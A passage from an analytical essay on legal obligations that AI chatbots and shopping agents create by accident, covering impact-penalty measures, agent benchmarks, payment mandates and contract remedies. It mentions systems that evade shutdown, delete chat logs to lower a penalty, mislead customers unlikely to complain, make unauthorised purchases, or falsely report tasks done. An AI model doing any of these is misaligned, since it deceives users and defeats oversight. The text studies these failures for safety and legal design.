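Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised reachability from states to goals. The designer gives the system some auxiliary goals, which need not include the one the designer really cares about. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing, the "no-op":

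Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|.

The absolute value makes gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown, and so keep its ability to pursue its goals, without penalty. A measure that counted only the company's losses would also miss an obligation the system created by tricking a customer into owing the company money, because that debt improves the company's prospects.

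Suppose the company's cash is the only auxiliary goal and the promise creates a claim for $650.88, the damages in Moffatt's case. If the system's model puts the customer's chance of enforcing the claim at 30%, the promise reduces expected cash by 0.3 × $650.88, so the penalty is $195.26. If the model puts that chance at zero, the penalty is 0.

Since Q is calculated for the best possible pursuit of the goal, the 30% must be the chance that the customer gets paid even if the company does everything it can to keep the money. If the system could delete the chat log, that chance would fall, which would lower the penalty without changing the debt.

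Delay reduces the penalty further. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 per step in their experiments. If a step were a day, the 460 days between Moffatt's chat and the tribunal's order would reduce $195.26 to about $31. They also divided the penalty by a scale, such as the total the system could attain after doing nothing, and multiplied it by a weight, 0.67 by default. For a company with $1 million in cash, the undiscounted $195.26 would become a penalty of about 0.00013, which is negligible compared with a task reward of 1.

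### What the model leaves out

Both formulas compare whatever states and forecasts the designer supplies. They register an obligation if the model distinguishes owing from not owing, or at least predicts that owing will lead to some loss. When they miss an obligation, the problem is in the state description and the world model rather than in the formulas.

Adding more auxiliary goals does not help a side-effect measure distinguish two situations that its model treats as the same state. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals worked surprisingly well in their small grid worlds, and that as few as five could be enough. But each goal assigns values to the states in the model, so it must give both situations the same value.

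A better model would still not distinguish an authorised refund from an unauthorised one. Suppose a manager approves a refund and the chatbot tells the customer. The airline moves from A to B, and the reachability penalty is 1/3, the same as for the false promise. The attainable-utility penalty may be higher for the authorised refund, because a manager's written approval makes the customer's claim easier to enforce. If the chance of enforcement rose from 30% to 90%, the penalty would rise from $195.26 to $585.79.

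In principle the task reward makes up the difference, as it does for the omelette. That works if the reward depends on whether the manager approved the refund, but if it depends on how satisfied the customer is, the false promise may be rewarded just as much as a true one. The designer therefore has to specify what the system is permitted to do, because neither penalty does.

### Measures for language-model agents

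Side-effect penalties have had little direct use outside small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this partly to the penalties' need for observable states, which a designer can list for a grid of squares but not for a setting that includes email, websites and people.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models. An overseer could estimate whether each draft reply would commit the company, and so register a false promise without a list of states.

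More often, researchers test agents for side effects or block risky actions, and developers give their models written guidance. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for instance, OpenAI expects models to fill in the details of vague instructions while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". *HarvestBench* (2026), which names the two penalties as predecessors, measures how much an agent will give up to avoid killing animals.

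Several tests of customer-service agents rely on something close to the money-only model. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents help simulated customers of an airline and a shop. An agent passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the required strings. In one task a customer returns a water bottle, and the replies must include 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that processed the return, gave both figures and then invented a 90-day discount would still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while violating the shop's policy. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) also compares databases, and checks natural-language statements in only seven tasks.

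*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, comes closer to registering an obligation. It marks down an agent that invents a policy or misstates a fee or eligibility rule that the user could act on, even if the conversation succeeds. It would have marked down Air Canada's chatbot, but it would mark down the blogger's just as heavily, because it measures accuracy rather than obligation.

Benchmarks can also overlook whether an action was authorised. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that they accept an irreversible payment or message if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it later proves out of date or unauthorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for unauthorised changes in 201 office tasks, each with an explicit list of what the user has authorised. It counts every change outside the list, apart from minor bookkeeping. Eleven language models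 made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in about half of those runs the change reached someone outside the simulated workplace. In a typical failure, a model forwarded one of two emails with the same subject without asking which one the user meant.

Such a list does what neither penalty could, but it covers actions more than words. The authorisation check records that the agent replied to a customer and which parts of the message it filled in. If the user had authorised the reply, a false promise in its text would apparently pass the check.

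Two teams rate actions by whether anyone can undo them. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for steps to reverse each tool call, a command the agent sends to other software, and blocks the call if it finds no adequate ones. The gate would not check a promise in an ordinary chat reply, because the reply is not a tool call. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and cite relative reachability as a precedent. They put any message intended for outsiders in the least reversible class, even if the sender can delete it, so a false promise and a correct answer sent through a messaging tool would both belong there. Both teams state that their ratings do not measure authorisation.

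Research on promises comes closest to giving an AI system a separate state for B. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor an action. They studied promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from systems that cannot run again until the user writes. Without tools or information about their limits, four small open models made an impossible promise or falsely reported the job as done in 45.9% of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses.

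Wei and colleagues found that keeping track of what is owed can prevent mistakes. One small model still carried out a promise in 69% of runs after the person who had received it directly cancelled it. Explaining who may cancel a promise did not fix this error, but telling the models whether they were still bound by the promise helped. When the models kept their own ledger of commitments, four of the five tested stopped making the error.

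Such a ledger would record the wrong debtor for legal purposes. Both teams treat the AI system as the party that owes the action, and Tang and colleagues repeat a standard result that one agent cannot directly commit another. In law, however, a clerk can commit a shop, and the deployer owes any debt that its chatbot creates. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe more generally that computer scientists have developed too little theory about the outsiders who deal with an agent, although agency law is largely about them.

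### Traces and costs

Someone could correctly object that obligations always leave physical traces. The chatbot's reply was on Moffatt's screen and probably on a server. A complete physical description of the world would presumably also include the statute books and the habits of judges, and a clever enough observer could work out from it who owes what. Even a partial description is useful, because a company can search its chat logs for likely promises.

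But the same trace can accompany different obligations. A log of the promise of 100,000 yuan looks the same whether or not the law enforces it, and under the Hangzhou judges' reasoning, identical text could bind a company if business practice changed. A trace can also disappear while the obligation remains. If Moffatt had taken no screenshot, the airline would have owed the same money, though Moffatt would have found the debt harder to prove. A system penalized for traces could reduce the penalty by deleting them.

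A tougher objection is that only the expected cost of an obligation matters. A company that knows it loses $195.26 on average for each false promise can set a budget or buy insurance. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction of what a court will do to someone who breaks it, which implies that a duty no court will ever enforce is hardly a duty.

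Holmes's account fits a lawyer advising a client better than it fits the person deciding the case. Rivers had to decide whether Air Canada owed Moffatt money, not predict his own order. He also awarded interest from 17 November 2022, the day Moffatt first asked for the refund and nearly 15 months before the order. Interest compensates for late payment, so awarding it from that date implies that the money was already due. The damages due stayed the same over those months, even though the chance of enforcement presumably varied.

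The expected cost also depends on whose money is measured. The claim lowers the airline's expected wealth by $195.26 and raises the customer's by the same amount, so a measure of their combined wealth would show no change. An attainable utility measure that treated each party's cash as a separate goal would count the change twice, as $390.53.

Expected cost differs most clearly from obligation when nobody enforces the duty. Suppose fifty passengers relied on the false answer and none will complain. The airline's expected cost is zero, but each passenger has lost money and, if the tribunal's reasoning is right, has a legal claim. A system trained on expected cost could learn which customers never complain and mislead them without penalty. A follower of Holmes might say that those passengers have only a moral claim, but expected cost omits moral claims too.

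### A handful of small disputes

The evidence for the thesis is also thin. *Moffatt* was a small-claims decision made on limited argument, and its chatbot probably did not use a language model. The Hamm ruling may not be final, the Hangzhou judges found no obligation, and no court considered the BMW Toronto dispute.

However, the thesis is only that *some* side effects are normative, so one sound case would establish it, even if that case did not involve a language model. The cryptocurrency dispute in Singapore is a good candidate, because the country's highest court upheld the contracts. The exchange's software had the task of buying ether, but that task did not require an obligation to pay about 250 times the market price. The dispute was also large, with thousands of bitcoin at stake.

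The objection is stronger against any claim about how common normative side effects are. The 15.2% in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is a rate of unauthorised changes in tasks with deliberate traps. Many of those changes, such as a stray comment on an internal ticket, would create no obligation. To estimate how often chatbots create accidental obligations, someone would have to check a large sample of real conversations against the law that governs them and find out which customers relied on what they read.

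## Preventing and undoing unintended obligations

Deployers can avoid many unintended obligations without measuring them. Some precautions prevent an obligation by removing something the law requires for it to arise, such as an offer or a customer's reasonable reliance. Others leave the obligation in place but reduce the loss or move it to someone else.

### Controlling what the chatbot displays

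The most direct precaution is to prevent the chatbot from giving customers false information. A deployer can restrict the chatbot to certain topics, so that a parcel-tracking assistant declines every question about refunds. The software can display the company's approved policy text instead of an answer written by a language model. The deployer can also filter the model's drafts, as the clinic in Hamm did with the word "Facharzt".

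When filters and fixed text work, they stop false statements from reaching anyone, so no obligation arises. But a filter that blocks the word "refund" will miss "we'll send you the difference". Fixed text becomes false when the policy changes and nobody updates the chatbot. That error is easier to call careless than one a model made up, because a person wrote the text.

A safeguard that fails can still help the deployer in a negligence case as evidence of care, as the warnings did in Hangzhou. It does not help against a contract claim or a German order to stop, because neither depends on fault.

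### Limiting authority

A deployer can also tell customers what its chatbot has no power to do. If Quinn's first text had said "I can't make offers, and a manager must confirm any price," Giacomelli could not reasonably have treated the figure as final, so there would have been no offer to accept. Such a notice gives much less protection against misrepresentation claims, which don't require an offer. The notice must also match what the company does. If managers approve every quote without looking, customers will learn to treat the chatbot's quotes as final.

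Handing the conversation to an employee has a similar effect if it happens early enough. Quinn mentioned "the team" only after it had quoted a price.

The equivalent precaution for an AI shopping agent is to ask the user before paying. Operator skipped this step when it ordered eggs for Fowler, and OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This safeguard is more reliable if the payment software blocks the purchase until a person approves it, because it then doesn't depend on the model asking.

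South, Marro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that frequent requests for approval can cause "prompt fatigue", in which users approve requests without reading them. They recommend using fixed rules for routine actions and asking users only about rare or sensitive ones. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, similarly suggests pausing when the merchant or amount is unusual or the payment method is new. Buying a $34 water filter might meet none of these conditions, except perhaps that of an unusual merchant.

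A prompt that asks only "Buy this filter for $34?" does not tell the user that the purchase includes a subscription. Goodwin thinks that having users review the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk more, but would make the product less attractive. As a compromise, Goodwin suggests that the agent analyse the terms and alert the user to unfavourable ones. In the filter example, the alert could mention the subscription.

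Confirmation has a legal cost for the user, who can no longer easily argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

### When disclaimers work

A disclaimer tries to limit what a reader may reasonably conclude from a chatbot's answer, without changing the answer itself. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, tells users that they "should not rely solely" on its chatbots' answers, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Faire, a wholesale marketplace, describes its assistant's responses as suggestions for consideration only. A customer who has read such a warning will find it harder to show that they reasonably relied on an answer or took it for an offer.

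Specific warnings work better than general ones. "Answers may contain mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it does not help a customer decide which to doubt. Hinojosa similarly argues that consumers cannot tell authorised promises from unauthorised ones when they rely on them. Moffatt would have had the information they needed if a notice beside Air Canada's reply had read "You must apply for this fare before booking." A warning in terms of use that nobody opens does little to change what customers believe, and one that appears after the purchase is too late.

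A company also has a weak case for disowning answers to questions it invited. If it has hidden its phone number and sends everyone to the chatbot, it has little reason to object when customers believe the chatbot's answers. A general warning should therefore carry more weight when a customer asks a parcel-tracking assistant about tax than when they ask it where their parcel is.

Consumer law adds firmer limits. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. The trader cannot exclude liability for that term in the small print, but a qualification given on the same occasion can limit the term itself. If a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that parking is free, adding "but check with reception, because this changes" could protect the hotel, whereas a clause in the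 booking terms disclaiming liability for everything the chatbot displays would not.

In the United States, a disclaimer that puts all responsibility for an AI agent's purchases on its user may be unconscionable, as Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes.

### What a signed mandate can block

A shop usually cannot see what a user told their AI agent. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks for a shirt under $30 and adds "do not buy it", but the agent buys one. The shop has a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. Each record is accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task.

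South and colleagues propose that users issue a *delegation token*, a digitally signed record that identifies the user and the agent and can state what the agent may do and until when. They think limits stated only in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce. In their scheme, a language model translates the user's instructions into precise rules, which the user checks. They acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation.

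Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies a similar idea to shopping. If the user will not be present at the checkout, they sign "open" mandates that list conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that particular purchase, and the shop and the payment companies compare the two sets. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which a user wants one pair of limited-edition trainers:

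| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Open checkout mandate, version 1 | Identifies the format |
| Line items | One pair of SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's size 9 | Fixes the product and quantity |
| Allowed merchants | Demo Merchant | Fixes the shop |
| Agent's key | A public cryptographic key | Stops other agents using the mandate |
| Issue and expiry times | One hour apart | Limits how long the agent has |
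| Amount range | $0 to $200 | Caps the price |
| Allowed payees | Demo Merchant | Fixes who receives the money |
| Reference | A digital fingerprint of the checkout mandate | Ties the payment to this task |

The last three fields belong to a separate payment mandate, which also contains the agent's key and the expiry time. In the example, the agent signs both closed mandates for a $199 pair within 20 seconds. The shop has already signed the order details, including standard shipping and 30-day returns.

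A mandate like this would have stopped several of the purchases discussed earlier. A $100 limit would have blocked the £250 running shoes because both the amount and the currency were wrong. A quantity limit would have blocked the 101 two-packs of dog food. Fowler wanted only a search, so he would not have signed a mandate, and a shop that required one would have refused the order for eggs. But if he had signed a standing mandate for groceries up to $40, the order could have gone through.

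The water filter would also go through, because it is the right product at an acceptable price. AP2's standard conditions cover merchants, products, amounts, dates, payment methods and repeat payments, but not a shop's legal terms, so the arbitration clause would pass unnoticed. Unless the mandate allowed repeat payments, it would not cover the subscription's later charges, and the user would have good evidence for disputing them. The shop could still argue that the contract required the user to pay.

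Developers can add new conditions, such as "no automatic renewal". A shop must reject a purchase if it does not recognise a condition, so a new condition would protect the user but also block purchases from every shop that had not adopted it.

Goodwin gives an example that would be harder to prevent. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags, so the ticket is useless.

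Mandates also affect what the shop and the user can claim afterwards. A shop that has received a mandate with a $100 limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend more, so it cannot rely on apparent authority if the agent does. A user who signed a mandate that fits the purchase will find it just as hard to deny authorising it.

A mandate that the shop does not check prevents nothing and serves only as evidence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover the details of resolving disputes and keeping records. Luitel adds that AP2 does not determine who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's request to the final outcome across all the companies involved.

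### Ways of undoing an obligation

The reachability measure rates how easy it is to return to an earlier state. In law, that also depends on who must agree and how much time has passed.

| Route | Who must agree | By when | Usual cost | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an offer | Nobody | Before acceptance | Little or nothing | Anything the customer did in reliance on the offer |
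| Rescission for mistake | Nobody, but a judge decides if the other side objects | Promptly after discovering the mistake | Returning what was received, sometimes with compensation | Wasted time and any legal fees |
| Error correction under UETA | Nobody | Promptly after learning of the error | Returning the goods or money | The seller's costs of handling the order |
| EU withdrawal right | Nobody | Usually 14 days after delivery | Often the return postage | The seller's costs and any wear on the goods |
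| Release | The person who is owed | Any time | Whatever that person asks | Anything already spent or paid |
| Breach with compensation | Nobody | Any time | Roughly the value of the lost bargain | A duty to pay replaces the duty to perform |

**Revoking the offer** comes closest to restoring the earlier state, but the deployer has to reach the customer before the customer accepts. Some legal systems also restrict revocation. In Germany, an offer normally binds the person who made it for as long as a reply could be expected, unless they made it non-binding.

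**Rescission** unwinds a contract and returns both sides to where they were before it. German law is more generous to the mistaken party than the common-law rule on snapping up, because it lets that party withdraw a misstated declaration even if the other side was innocent. The mistaken party must act without undue delay and compensate an innocent counterparty for losses from relying on the declaration. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a laptop that an online shop had sold for €245 because faulty software had changed the intended price of €2,650. Quinn's figure may have come from a similar error, so a German dealership might have escaped a completed contract by paying for, say, the customer's wasted journey.

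Section 10 of UETA provides a narrow right of **error correction**. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, lets an individual avoid the effect of their own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used it or benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this right.

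The rule applies to the hypothetical customer who typed $2,500 instead of $25,000 when selling a car to a dealership's chatbot. If the chatbot accepted without showing a confirmation screen, an American customer could probably return the money and recover the car. If it did show one, the customer would not have this right, because they would have had a chance to notice the missing zero.

It is less clear whether the rule helps people whose own AI agents make mistakes. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that users may be able to escape an agent's purchase if they had no opportunity to correct the error. But the official comments limit this part of section 10 to errors made by individuals, and leave a program's errors to other rules. The rule also may not cover someone who mistypes an instruction to their own shopping agent, because it requires the person to be dealing with the electronic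 agent "of another person".

Another part of section 10 may be more useful. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. In one example from the official comments, the buyer's own system changes an order from 100 items to 1,000, which is close to what happened with the dog food. South and colleagues compare authenticated delegation to such a security procedure. If a judge agreed, a shop that had promised to check mandates but skipped the check could lose the sale.

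**The EU's withdrawal right** lets consumers return most goods bought online within 14 days of delivery, without showing a mistake or giving a reason. The trader must refund the price and standard delivery charge, but the consumer usually pays to send the goods back. Since June 2026, EU law has required traders to provide an online withdrawal function, which an AI agent could presumably use as easily as it used the checkout.

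The right would cover the first water filter, but not Fowler's eggs, because perishable goods are excluded. A hotel booking for particular dates is also excluded. For regular deliveries of goods, the 14-day withdrawal period starts at the first delivery, so a user who learns of the subscription three months later is normally too late. If the trader failed to inform the consumer of the right to withdraw, the period can last up to 12 months longer. If the trader showed that information only to software, there might be a dispute over whether the consumer had received it.

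**Release** is possible at any time, but only if the person who is owed agrees. It is practical for one customer and much less so for ten thousand people who received the same mistaken offer. In common-law countries, a release generally also requires a formal deed or something given in exchange.

A deployer can **breach** a contract without anyone's agreement, but this does not undo the obligation, and the deployer owes compensation. If BMW Toronto had contracted to pay $27,162.79 for a car worth $20,000 and then refused, it would have owed Giacomelli about $7,163, the same amount it would have lost by buying the car. A deployer gains from breach only when performing the contract would cost it more than the compensation, for example when a chatbot has sold something that is no longer in stock.

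None of these routes could have put Moffatt back in their position before the chatbot's reply. Moffatt had already travelled, so the tribunal could only order payment.

### Who bears the loss

When an AI agent makes an unwanted purchase, the user may first complain to a bank. Goodwin explains that US rules on transfers from bank accounts presume that a payment is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the means to make it, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer wanted. For credit cards, apparent authority can be enough to make a charge authorised, but cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

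If a cardholder successfully disputes a payment, the shop often bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes how the card issuer reimburses the customer and then recovers the money through the shop's bank, unless the shop can prove that the customer authorised the payment. Shops therefore have a strong reason to want signed mandates. According to Goodwin, Visa now requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to verify instructions, enforce limits and keep records. Complying with these rules does not protect the companies from claims by their own users.

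Some shops have tried to settle in their terms who is responsible for an agent's purchases. In March 2026 the American retailer Target changed its terms to cover shopping through Google's Gemini. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reported that if a customer authorises the agent, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Customers must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything they think is unauthorised, and Target does not guarantee that an agent will act exactly as the customer intends. Customers can revoke the agent's access in their account settings, which stops future orders but does not cancel earlier ones.

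A clause like Target's lets the shop answer the argument that the agent exceeded its authority. It cannot remove mandatory legal rights, such as error correction under section 10, and it does not stop a customer from seeking compensation from the agent's provider.

That claim would be straightforward if the agent were a person. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50. Software has no money, but Stern and Greenwood suggest in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the company operating a shopping agent might itself be the user's legal agent. It would then owe the user loyalty and could be liable for exceeding its authority. They have seen some providers' terms that state this relationship, but other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties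 are so demanding.

Providers also publish rules for how their systems should behave. According to AARP, OpenAI says that ChatGPT will ask permission before consequential actions such as making a purchase or sending an email, and that it has trained the system to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Asking before sending an email helps prevent unwanted commitments, but only if the user notices any commitment the email contains. These rules do not commit OpenAI to paying when the system fails to follow them.

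There is no settled standard yet for who should pay when an agent makes a wrong purchase. Mastercard says it is still working on the question with AI companies. Fortune (2026) quotes a view that companies are negotiating liability with one another case by case. It also reports that terms have a practical limit, because a loyal customer whose agent buys the wrong blazer will probably still go to the shop and expect a refund.
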